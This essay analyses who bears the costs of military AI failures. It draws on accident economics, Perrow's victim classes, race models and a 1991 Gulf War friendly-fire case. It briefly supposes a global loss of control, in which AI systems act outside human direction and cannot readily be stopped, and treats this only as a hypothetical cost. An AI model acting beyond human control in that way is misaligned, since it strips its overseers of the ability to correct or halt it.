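# Externalized and self-borne costs of military AI failures

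## Who pays when a military AI system fails?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, recognise targets, shoot down incoming missiles and sort through intelligence. Any of these systems can fail, and who suffers depends on the kind of failure. An army whose drone gets lost loses the drone and perhaps a battle, but if the drone misidentifies a family's car as a military truck and strikes it, the family dies and the army may lose little more than the munition.

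The *fielding state* is the state whose armed forces deploy the system. Harm to its own forces, missions, budget or population is a *self-borne cost*, and harm to other people or other states is an *externalized cost*. The terms come from economics, where the standard example is a factory that pays for its coal but not for the damage its smoke does downwind, and so burns more coal than it would if it paid for both. Applied to armies, the same reasoning suggests the hypothesis that states spend too little on preventing failures that harm others. This could be false, or true of only some failures, and testing it requires first sorting failures by who bears the harm.

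### What counts as military AI

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a Harvard study group, defines AI as any digital or physical system that does work normally requiring human intelligence, such as perception or decision-making, and that can cope with a changing environment more or less on its own. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls for special oversight of a narrower group of systems, those that cannot function without machine learning and that help to decide on lethal force. This group excludes older weapons such as Israel's Harpy, a radar-seeking munition from the late 1980s, because its simple tracking functions behave predictably. The narrower definition makes sense for regulators, but the broad one is more useful here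 because rule-based air defences have a record of failures going back decades, while the newer software has a short record, much of it secret.

Automated air defences are the oldest kind of military AI system still in wide use. The American Patriot missile battery, which entered service in the 1980s, has an automatic mode that tracks and classifies an object and launches an interceptor unless the crew steps in. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect in January 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input once activated. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks by missiles and other materiel need only the ordinary approvals for buying weapons.

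Target recognition software learns from examples to tell objects apart, such as a tank from a tractor. Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that finds a target and crashes into it. It reportedly uses AI to pick targets by itself, and Russian forces have used it widely in Ukraine.

Decision-support software combines data from many sensors and suggests to a commander what to strike or do next. A current example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to use neural networks to classify objects in battlefield data. Israel's Lavender and Gospel do comparable work with satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage.

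The newest kind is the AI agent, a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks without a person prompting each step. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department insists that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported that concerns persist about the power and governance of such agents.

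### What counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. The causes it lists include coding errors, operator mistakes, bad interfaces, jamming, enemy decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The department most wants to avoid an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

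A failure here means an unintended result. If a commander orders a strike on an apartment block, knowing who lives there, and the guidance works as intended, the system has not failed, however many people die. The order may be a crime, but spending more on reliability would not have prevented the deaths.

Failures are harder to distinguish from intended harm when a person approves a machine's mistake. Suppose that decision-support software labels a clinic as a barracks, an officer accepts the label, and the missile lands where the officer sent it. Every component after the label worked, but this is still a failure because the officer did not intend to hit a clinic. Most errors by agents and decision-support tools would take this form, since such software causes harm through the people who believe it.

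An army can also knowingly accept mistakes. The Pentagon's directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It says this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon would have to never fire to achieve that. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but somebody has to decide what level is acceptable. Each mistaken strike is still a failure, but the threshold that allows a certain number of them is a choice, and who pays for the mistakes might matter in choices like this one.

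### The main failures, sorted

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces. The table lists these two cases separately because allied soldiers belong to another state. Inadvertent escalation is the start or widening of a conflict that no government intended. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. No global loss of control has happened, so the last row is based only on argument.

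| Failure | First victims | Who else pays | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission failure: a drone misses its target, or a defence lets a missile through | The fielding state's troops, who lose support they counted on | Its taxpayers, who replace the equipment | Almost all self-borne |
| Friendly fire on own forces: a battery shoots down one of its own side's jets | The fielding state's aircrew or soldiers | Its defence budget; units that stop trusting the system | Almost all self-borne |
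| Harm to own civilians: an interceptor falls on a home city | Residents of the fielding state | Its emergency services; the government, which must answer to the bereaved | Mostly self-borne |
| Harm to allies: a battery shoots down a partner's jet | Allied troops or civilians | The ally's budget; the fielding state, if the ally helps it less | Mixed |
| Harm to foreign civilians: a drone takes a car for a military truck | People living where the fighting is | Their families and their state; the fielding state, if it pays compensation or makes new enemies | Mostly externalized |
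| Inadvertent escalation: a border system answers warning shots with fire | Troops and residents on both sides | Both populations, their allies and their trading partners | Mixed, and possibly huge on both sides |
| Global loss of control | Unknown | Everyone, the fielding state's population included | Mostly externalized, though the self-borne part could be total |

The last column is a scale, and few cases fall at either end. For example, on 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in apparent friendly fire, American military says* put the price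 of the jets at nearly $40 million each, or about $120 million in total. The United States lost the aircraft, but the error also harmed Kuwait, because the jets belonged to the partner that was fighting its attacker.

The case is a better example of how costs are divided than of AI failure. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relayed reports on the preliminary findings, which suggest that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles. If so, a pilot probably made the mistake, but the costs would have been divided the same way if an automated battery had made it.

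Who bears the cost of a military AI failure depends on where the war is fought as well as on what goes wrong. Ukraine has fielded the Saker Scout, a small drone, on the same battlefield as Russia's Lancet. If each mistook a farmer's van in a Ukrainian village for an army vehicle, the dead would be Ukrainian both times. The cost would be self-borne for Ukraine and externalized for Russia, even if the software error were identical. States fighting on their own territory are therefore a useful test of the hypothesis.

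Escalation is hard to place on a scale from externalized to self-borne costs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an AI system patrolling a border, which protects soldiers but could misread warning shots as an attack and fire back, or advise its commanders to. A war that began this way would kill people in both countries. Loss of control is similarly hard to place. A state with a twentieth of the world's population would bear roughly a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe, but that could mean the deaths of all its citizens. A state's *cost share*, the fraction of the harm it bears, can therefore be small even when the amount is enormous.

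### Perrow's four classes of victim

The American sociologist Charles Perrow sorted the victims of civilian technology in a similar way in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He studied nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other hazardous systems, and argued that some accidents are inevitable where parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads quickly between them.

Perrow's four classes of victims are ordered by their distance from the system, according to Ohio University's *Book Review*. First-party victims are the operators and other workers on the site. Second-party victims use or serve the system without controlling it, like a ship's passengers or a driver delivering to a chemical plant. They accept the risk to some degree, though an unemployed person who takes a dangerous job may not feel free to refuse it. Third-party victims are bystanders, like a family whose house is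 under a falling airliner. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations who can be harmed by toxic chemicals or radiation. They get no benefit from the activity but bear much of its burden.

Much of this carries over to war. The crew of an air defence battery are operators, and the pilots who fly past it and trust it to recognise them are something like users. Civilians under a strike are bystanders, and a nuclear exchange that began with a software error would harm people not yet born. But Perrow sorted victims by their distance from the machine, while whether a cost is self-borne or externalized depends on which state the victims belong to. People who live beside a reactor can usually vote in the country that licensed it and sue in its courts, but people who live under a foreign army's drones usually cannot vote in that army's country and have little prospect in court. Perrow's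 third class, bystanders, therefore covers two rows of the table, one near each end of the scale.

Military AI can also remove operators from danger. In the industries Perrow studied, operators are often the first to get hurt, and according to the Ohio University account, accidents at US nuclear power plants had harmed nobody else. Someone who flies an armed drone from a distant base is in no physical danger from its mistakes.

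Perrow's definition of an accident also fits some military failures poorly, because it requires both damage to people or objects and disruption of the system itself. A drone that kills the wrong person may keep working normally, so an army that looked only for disruption to its own operations would record the sortie as a success.

### The state's cost and its decision-makers' cost

A state's self-borne cost falls on only some of its people. In a friendly-fire accident, soldiers die, and their commander loses troops and perhaps a promotion. Taxpayers fund the replacement aircraft. A minister suffers politically if the public notices and objects. The contractor that built the system might lose future orders, or might win the contract to repair it. Behaviour depends on the *decision-makers' cost*, the part of the harm that reaches the people who set the safety budget and choose how cautious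 the system should be. This can be close to zero even when the state's self-borne cost is high.

Conversely, an officer who faces a court martial over the deaths of foreign villagers bears a heavy personal cost for a harm that the state as a whole has externalized.

There is little evidence on how the costs of military AI failures are divided within a government, and civilian industry is the nearest guide. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on normal accident theory, Perrow observed that investigators generally blame operators first. This is convenient because operators can be replaced or retrained without overhauling the system around them. The Pentagon's AI principles make its personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, which on paper covers designers and generals as well as the soldiers who operate the systems, but if Perrow's pattern holds in armies, most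 of the blame will still fall on the soldiers.

Organisations can also shift costs to outsiders, where they are harder to see. Perrow described petrochemical firms that gave their riskiest maintenance work to outside contractors, whose deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics. He also described a large reinsurance company that found it earned more by shifting premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully, so it hired more traders and cut back its property inspectors. Losses on risky properties rose, but the trading gains more than covered them. The decision was profitable for the company, while the public lived with the extra fires and explosions, which Perrow called the "socialization of risk".

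Armed forces have shown a similar pattern. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, and Perrow's entry summarises his finding that safety lost out to group interests, production pressures and "macho" values. The cost of a nuclear accident at an American base would have been largely self-borne, since it would mostly have harmed Americans, yet the organisations in charge still neglected it. This counts against any simple version of the hypothesis that a state takes good care wherever it would bear the cost of failure itself.

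Paying for accidents does not reliably prevent them. According to the Ohio University account of Perrow's book, nuclear power companies knew they could pass most of the costs of an accident on to their customers. Petrochemical companies had strong economic reasons to be safe, and most were mature and well run. They still had system accidents because their processes were so complex and tightly linked. Therefore, neither a friendly-fire death nor the death of a foreign civilian proves that an army spent too little on safety. Better evidence would be what the army spent beforehand and what it changed afterwards.

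## Why would it matter who pays?

An army's spending on preventing a failure should reflect what the failure would cost everyone, but the army may consider only its own costs. Economists have studied this problem with drivers, factories and other private parties that can injure strangers, and much of their reasoning also applies to states that field risky weapons.

### Accidents that happen to strangers

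Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, did much of this work. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause losses of 100. With no precautions, the chance of an accident is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total of 13 including expected losses. High care costs 6 but lowers the chance only to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best for society as a whole, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

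An injurer who owes the victims nothing has no financial reason to pay for care. In Shavell's example, the injurer therefore takes no care, and the total cost is 15 instead of 13. Strict liability, a rule that makes injurers pay for all the harm they cause, solves this because the injurer's costs then equal the total cost to everyone.

Making the injurer pay for some of the harm might not lead them to take more care. If the injurer in Shavell's example pays half of any loss, moderate care still costs 3 but reduces their expected payments by only 2.5, so they again take no care. With these numbers, taking care saves the injurer money only if they bear more than 60% of the loss.

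The closest parallel in accident law to a state that bears a fraction of the harm is the judgment-proof problem, in which an injurer cannot afford to pay for all of it. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), such injurers have too little reason to reduce risk and too much reason to take up risky activities. States usually have the money, but often nobody can make them pay. Patchy enforcement has a similar effect. An army that paid in full for only one in five of the civilian deaths it caused would on average bear a fifth of the cost. Shavell's remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability is to raise the payment proportionally when they are held liable, in this case to five times the harm.

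Customers are better protected from a product's risks than strangers are. Shavell showed that if buyers can see how risky a product is, firms will take proper care even without liability, because careless firms lose customers. He thinks large commercial buyers often know the risks fairly well, since they buy repeatedly and in quantity. Armies buy from arms makers in much the same way, so a contractor has a commercial reason to fix the faults the army cares about. People hit by a strike are not customers, so their losses affect the design only as far as the army, or somebody with power over it, cares about them.

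### How much a state would spend

In the standard model, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out formally, an injurer who must pay for all harm chooses care x to minimize x + p(x)h. Here p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. A state choosing its safety spending s faces a similar problem, except that it may not care about all of the harm. It minimizes

s + θ·p(s)·L

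where L is the total harm from a failure, to everyone, and θ is the state's cost share. A state can also count harm that it does not suffer, out of conscience, respect for law or fear of reprisal, so θ includes whatever part of the harm the state bears or counts in its decisions.

A simple assumption about how money reduces risk is p(s) = p0·e^(−ks). The chance of failure with no safety spending is p0, and k measures how well the money works. Each extra $1 million removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains, so early fixes do more than late ones. The state keeps spending until the last $1 million saves it exactly $1 million in expected losses, which happens when θ·k·p0·L·e^(−ks) = 1. Its best choice is therefore

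s* = ln(θ·k·p0·L)/k

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose a failure would do $10 billion of harm and has a 10% chance of happening if the state spends nothing on safety. Suppose also that k is 0.02 per $ million, so each $1 million spent removes about 2% of the remaining risk. These numbers are invented to show how the state's spending choice changes with the cost share.

| Cost share (θ) | Safety spending | Remaining chance of failure | Expected harm to everyone | Spending plus expected harm |
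|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $200 million |
| 0.5 | $115 million | 1% | $100 million | $215 million |
| 0.25 | $80 million | 2% | $200 million | $280 million |
| 0.1 | $35 million | 5% | $500 million | $535 million |
| 0.05 | Nothing | 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion |

A state that bears a twentieth of the harm spends nothing on prevention, because its first $1 million would prevent about $20 million of expected harm but save the state itself only about $1 million.

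Each time a state's share of the cost halves, its safety spending falls by about $35 million and the remaining risk doubles, until spending reaches zero. Compared with the best outcome for everyone, a state that bears half the cost wastes only about $15 million, while one that bears a twentieth wastes $800 million. If safety spending works roughly this way, making a state bear some of the cost of the harm would achieve most of what full liability would. Shavell's example suggested the opposite because the injurer had to buy care in large steps. Real safety measures probably come in both small and large steps. An army can buy extra hours of testing a few at a time, but it may have to buy a new sensor for the whole fleet or not at all.

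Spending nothing on safety is sometimes the right choice. With the same p0 and k, safety spending is not worthwhile if a failure would cost less than $500 million in total, whoever pays. Underinvestment means spending less than the amount that would minimize the cost to everyone, so the budget alone is not enough to identify it.

The cost share also affects how often a state uses a weapon. Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do a risky activity from how much they do it. Under the negligence rule, injurers pay only if they took less care than the courts require, so they take the required care but do the activity too often. In one of his examples, a firm spends 12 to make each unit of its product with proper care, and each unit causes a further 3 of expected damage to strangers. A customer who values the product at 13 will buy it, although its true cost is 15.

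An army that only has to take reasonable precautions might check every target properly and still fly missions that do more harm than they are worth, because other people bear the harm from the remaining mistakes. The law of war addresses this by forbidding attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage, but the attacker judges what is excessive.

### How sure a system must be before it fires

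A state can also shift risk onto others without changing its budget, by changing how confident a system must be before it fires.

Suppose that an air defence battery puts the probability that an approaching object is hostile at q. Firing at a harmless object costs Cf, and the battery makes that mistake with probability 1 − q. Holding fire against an enemy costs Cm, and it makes that mistake with probability q. Firing is the cheaper choice when q·Cm is greater than (1 − q)·Cf, or in other words when q exceeds

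Cf/(Cf + Cm)

If a wrongful shot costs 40 and a missed enemy costs 10, the battery should fire only when it is more than 80% sure the target is an enemy. A state that counts a quarter of the cost of a wrongful shot treats that cost as 10, and its threshold drops to 50%. If it counts only a twentieth, it treats the cost as 2 and the threshold drops to 17%, so the battery will fire at some objects that are probably harmless.

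If 100 objects approach, each with a 60% chance of being hostile, a battery that holds fire lets through about 60 enemies at a cost of 10 each, or 600 in total. A battery that fires at everything hits about 40 harmless objects at a cost of 40 each, or 1,600 in total. Holding fire is much better for everyone taken together, but a state that counts only a quarter of the cost of wrongful shots puts the cost of firing at 400, which is less than 600, so it fires.

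This happens because the state discounts the harm from shooting down a harmless foreign aircraft but not the harm from missing an enemy, which usually falls on its own troops or cities. When the harmless aircraft are its own, the state counts both harms in full and keeps the threshold at 0.8. The same battery is therefore likely to be more cautious where its own side's pilots are flying than where only foreign airliners are.

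A state that cares about others may still set a low threshold, because waiting can be dangerous. The crew of a ship may lose the ship if they wait too long to shoot at an incoming missile. If a missed enemy costs 160 and a wrongful shot still costs 40, the right threshold is 0.2 even for a state that counts every cost in full. To infer a state's cost share from its threshold, someone would need to know both the threshold and how dangerous it was to wait, and armies rarely publish either.

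The calculation also assumes that q is accurate. Software might report 90% confidence that each object in a group is hostile when only 60% of them are. A threshold of 0.8 would then offer little protection. The army might not find this out without realistic tests, so the choice again depends on the safety budget.

### A small share of an enormous loss

Both formulas depend on θ multiplied by the harm, which is the state's own loss in absolute terms. With the numbers above, a state that bears 5% of a $10 billion failure would lose $500 million and spend nothing on prevention. If it bore 5% of a $1 trillion failure, it would lose $50 billion and spend about $230 million, which is more than the $150 million spent by a state that bears all of the $10 billion failure.

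The spending would still be too low, leaving a 0.1% chance of disaster. The best choice for everyone would be to spend about $380 million and bring the chance down to 0.005%. But the example shows why a state might not ignore a global loss of control, even though most of the victims would be foreigners.

An enormous loss motivates care only if the people in charge believe the danger is real. A government that put the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at one in a million would spend nothing, and if it were right, spending nothing would also be the best choice for everyone. For a global loss of control, estimates of p0 are partly guesswork, and wrongly believing the risk is negligible reduces spending just as bearing a tiny share of the cost does.

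### Reasons to want reliable weapons anyway

Militaries have their own reasons to want weapons that work. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, pointed out that they want control over their own forces and systems they can trust. Military equipment is often tougher than its commercial equivalent, even when that makes it bigger, heavier or harder to use.

Some of this effort also protects other people without extra work. A drone that mistakes a van for a military truck wastes a munition and leaves the real truck on the road, so the army has a reason to fix the fault even if it does not care who was in the van. Where one fault harms both the army and others, the army's self-interest might be enough reason to fix it.

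An army's incentive to avoid harming its own troops will not be enough to protect civilians where the two harms need different fixes. A radio beacon that identifies friendly vehicles helps an army avoid shooting its own side, but it does not protect a farmer whose van has no beacon.

Militaries also tolerate many accidents that hurt only themselves. According to Scharre, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents accounted for nearly 32% of all US military deaths in that period. He describes this as business as usual, though he notes that the US Navy's submarine force has extremely low accident rates thanks to rigorous procedures.

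The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane, planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called the vortex ring state, but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. The condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. Four crashes during development, including this one, killed 30 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

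The dead were American, so the Osprey's problems cannot be explained by harm that fell on foreigners. One possible explanation is the gap between the state's losses and its decision-makers' losses, since the crews died while the managers faced the deadline. Scharre offers another, arguing that the Pentagon did not knowingly trade 30 lives for the aircraft, because nobody knows a new machine's accident rate before testing it, and organisations can distort their own view of the risk. In terms of the formula, the managers may have had the wrong p0, and an army can make that mistake whoever bears the losses.

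Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, has made a more general argument that users' self-interest limits the damage from unsafe technology. If plane crashes mainly kill the people on board, then people will fly only when flying is worth the risk. Unsafe planes will not make the world much worse, because nobody will use them. For an unsafe technology to spread and do great harm anyway, he argues, it needs the right combination of features:

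- each unit has large benefits for its users
- each unit poses only a small risk to its users
- it creates large risks for other people
- its safety improves slowly

An armed drone that picks its own targets is useful to its army and keeps its operators out of danger, but it can kill bystanders. It is less clear whether its safety will improve slowly, because AI has been getting better very quickly but an enemy can undo some of the progress by introducing new decoys. The harm from a Patriot battery's mistakes falls less clearly on outsiders, since the aircraft it hits may belong to its own side.

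Garfinkel treats weapons of mass destruction as a special case. States value them enough to accept unusually high risks. The danger is also hard to eliminate through engineering, because it comes largely from bad human decisions, which are easier to make when the weapons are kept ready to use. Software that advises commanders during a crisis could have similar problems.

His aeroplane example applies less well to armed forces, because passengers can refuse to board a plane, while the Osprey's crews did not choose its test schedule.

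### What rivalry does to self-interest

A state that fears losing may accept risks to itself that it would otherwise refuse. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air despite the risk of accidents, and several crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968. That crash caused no nuclear explosion, but it was also a problem for Denmark, which governed Greenland and had a declared policy of keeping nuclear weapons off its territory. Denmark had good reason to want safer bombers but could not build them. The United States later relied on missiles and submarines instead, so self-interest did eventually lead it to a safer option.

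Military AI could follow a similar path. Scharre does not think there is an AI arms race, a view he based in 2021 partly on how little of the US defence budget went on AI. But he warned that states which believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems, especially in wartime. Slow bureaucracies do not prevent this. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

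*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to be the first to deploy a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Both states learn more about the technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without risk, so states have a reason to wait.

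Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner of the race loses nothing, and the other state loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for *enmity*, or how much each state minds the other's victory. Because e is less than 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

In this model, greater enmity either raises the risk of disaster or makes no difference, because enmity gives states their reason to cut corners. The result concerns the safest behaviour the two states can sustain, so real rivals might do worse. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed because the United States was developing a new weapon, while Russia might. The most reckless state can be one that is behind but still close enough to win by taking more risks.

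Safety research can backfire in the model, because states may use versions of a safer technology that they would otherwise have left alone. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state has a lead. If the most powerful version available has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state uses it. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it only if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both use it from the start. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

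Past that point, further improvements make the race safer. They are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states are already deploying the most powerful weapons they have. For an army, risk compensation might mean using target recognition software in a city after trusting it only in open desert. The software would make fewer mistakes per target, but more civilians might still die.

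Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still held in another version of the model, where a disaster harms only the state that deployed the technology. States in this version have one less reason to take risks, since they no longer need to win to keep a rival from causing a disaster that hurts them both. But they still cut corners because they want to win. The paper cites the US military's rapid change of aircraft during the Second World War as a historical example of harm that fell mainly on the deploying state. Aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during that period.

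This is a problem for the hypothesis, because rivalry alone makes both states careless in this version, which has no externalized accident cost.

Rivalry also weakens the argument that a small share of an enormous loss will motivate care. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, the cost of a catastrophe is the same for every player, so it cancels out when players decide how long to wait. Roughly, a government gains little from holding back if it expects a rival to run the same risk anyway. Private liability, which falls on whoever deploys an unsafe system, does not cancel out and still discourages deployment.

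The two models differ on whether a shared disaster deters anyone, since states in Stafford and colleagues' model hold back when the risk is high enough. The difference seems to depend mainly on what each state expects from its rival. Stafford and colleagues found a middle range of cases in which a state avoids the riskier choice only if it expects the other to do the same. Agreements might help, since Stafford and Trager (2022) found in *The IAEA Solution* that rivals can sometimes reduce risk through a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

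It would be useful to know how much of the pressure to hurry comes from rivalry and how much from costs that fall on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure on AI developers to race into discounting of the future, the hazard that each developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Only the imposed hazard corresponds to a low cost share, so a state that paid for every accident it caused would still be impatient and want to win.

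### What the hypothesis predicts

If an army's safety efforts depend on its share of a failure's costs, it should do less about failures that hurt others than about equally harmful failures that hurt itself. It should also demand more certainty before firing when its own people could be hit. A failure it used to ignore should get more attention once the victims' government can retaliate, a court can award damages, or the fighting moves onto home territory. For the same reason, Ukraine should be more careful than Russia with AI drones over Ukrainian villages. That comparison is imperfect because Ukraine is fighting for its survival, so missing an enemy does it more harm and it should be willing to fire with less certainty.

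The prediction is weaker for a global loss of control. Each state's own loss might be large enough to motivate some care, if its leaders take the danger seriously. Safety might also depend more on the least careful state than on the average one.

Comparing budgets will not show whether spending depends on who pays. Suppose a second kind of failure is as harmful as the one in the table but harder to prevent, so that k is 0.005 instead of 0.02. A state that bears the whole cost would spend about $320 million on preventing it, more than twice as much as on the easier problem, and would still face a 2% chance of failure. If k were 0.001, it would spend nothing. An army might therefore spend more or less on preventing friendly fire than on protecting civilians for reasons unrelated to who pays. Other factors, such as public attention, could also cause such a difference.

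The hypothesis could also become impossible to refute. If a state spends heavily to protect foreign civilians, a defender can always reply that it must be counting their deaths and so has a high θ. That reply is worthless without evidence for the high θ other than the spending itself, such as compensation the state has to pay, allies it could lose or voters who punish it.

Given independent evidence of that kind, several findings would count against the hypothesis. It would be weaker if an army were as careless with its own soldiers as with foreign civilians across many systems, not just the Osprey. It would also be weaker if a state spent heavily on protecting foreigners over a long period without being under pressure to do so. The strongest evidence against it would be a case where a cost moved from others to the fielding state, for example through a court ruling or the loss of an ally,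 and its army did not change how it tested or tuned its weapons.

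## Did friendly-fire deaths in the 1991 Gulf War make the US invest in identifying its own forces?

Friendly fire is a useful first case because nearly all of the harm falls on the state that fields the weapons. If self-interest were enough to make an army careful, the United States should have responded strongly after its own weapons killed 35 of its troops in the 1991 Gulf War. It responded quickly and spent more than $130 million on one identification device alone, but most of its vehicles never got that device. The weapons involved were mostly tanks and aircraft aimed by people, but their crews had to tell friend from enemy before firing, as target recognition software must now.

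### How the Pentagon counted the dead

In August 1991, the Pentagon announced that American fire had killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in 28 incidents. It had earlier estimated 11 dead and 15 wounded in six incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*. Friendly fire caused 24% of the 148 American combat deaths in the war. American A-10 pilots also killed nine British soldiers after mistaking their vehicles for an Iraqi column.

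The friendly-fire count rose because radiation detectors could show whether an American tank had hit a wrecked vehicle. American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave traces of radioactivity in whatever they pass through, and Iraq had no such shells. Iraqi rounds had also struck several of the vehicles that American tanks hit, so without the test the Army could easily have blamed the enemy.

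Pentagon officials said the most common cause of friendly fire was that troops could not positively identify ground vehicles. American gunners could hit a vehicle from farther away than they could recognise it. Their thermal sights showed heat, and at 2,000 metres a warm shape in rain or smoke could belong to either army. Hillman (1993), in *Task Force 1-41 Infantry*, described three such incidents in the force he had commanded. In two of them, Iraqi rocket-propelled grenades burst against American vehicles at night. Another American unit, seeing the bursts through its sights, mistook them for the flashes of enemy tank guns and fired on the vehicles the Iraqis were attacking.

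### A misread line on a display

In Hillman's third case, the earliest, a computer had the right answer. In the early hours of 17 February 1991, his troops were a few kilometres inside Iraq, spread along an east-west line marked on their maps as grid line 25. One company had fired missiles at three vehicles almost 4,000 metres away with no visible effect, and Apache attack helicopters arrived to destroy the vehicles.

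A ground radar vehicle stood at the far right of the American line. Its signal could set off the helicopters' warning systems, so its crew had to switch the radar off, but their radio was broken. A sergeant drove over in his Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, to make sure they did. The two vehicles were now side by side, some way from everyone else.

The ground commander sent the helicopters the enemy's last known position, near grid line 27. The flight leader, acting as his own gunner, reported two vehicles there, but he was looking at the Bradley and the radar vehicle, several kilometres to the south-east. His display showed both the position he was supposed to attack and the one his laser had just measured, and he read the wrong line. The American front curved on that side, so from the air the two vehicles seemed to be ahead of it. They also resembled the company's description of its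 targets. The helicopters did not carry the ground force's map markings, which might have corrected the impression.

Hillman identified three chances to catch the error:

- Another helicopter crew read out coordinates that put the targets on line 25. The leader moved closer to check, but a radar alarm sounded, and he broke off and lost track of the discrepancy.
- He correctly identified a different American vehicle and said his targets were to its right. The brigade commander thought he was describing a new group and asked if he could still hit the vehicles at line 27.
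- Just before firing, he started to read the target's coordinates aloud, but something in the cockpit distracted him.

His missiles killed two soldiers and wounded six. Both of the other crews then reported that their instruments had shown the targets on line 25. A simple program that compared the two positions could have warned him without having to recognise a Bradley.

### Was 24% really a jump?

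The figure shocked people partly because military writers had long put friendly fire at under 2% of casualties. That estimate came from a 1982 Army study by Charles Shrader, who collected 269 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam and acknowledged that the true rate could be higher.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, reviewed medical surveys in which doctors had recorded the cause of each wound. Its 1993 report, *Who Goes There*, concluded that a friendly-fire rate of 2% was unrealistic and that 15% to 20% might be normal. The breakdown of deaths below uses the Army's narrower definition of friendly fire for the older wars.

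| Survey | Deaths examined | Deaths from friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 99 | 13% |
| Bougainville, 1944, all deaths | 392 | 15% |
| Bougainville, 1944, autopsies only | 91 | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1967–68, autopsies | 500 | At least 10% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 148 | 24% |

The Vietnam figure is a minimum because the researchers counted only four kinds of weapon that the enemy almost certainly did not have. The surveys are small, and three of the four older ones come from jungle fighting in the Second World War, so they cannot establish an average for all wars. But every survey with good data found a rate far above 2%, and the highest rate matched that of the Gulf War.

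The Gulf War percentage was also high because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. If enemy action and other causes had killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have been 3% of the total. Better detection also raised the percentage. The Pentagon's first count of 11 dead would have put it at about 7%, and in earlier wars nobody had a uranium trace to correct the records.

So the United States had probably been killing its own troops at a substantial rate for decades. It bore such deaths itself in 1944 just as it did in 1991, but in 1944 the Army could overlook many of them. If a state bears a cost in full but doesn't count it, its leaders will behave as if its cost share were low.

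### Quick fixes and new training

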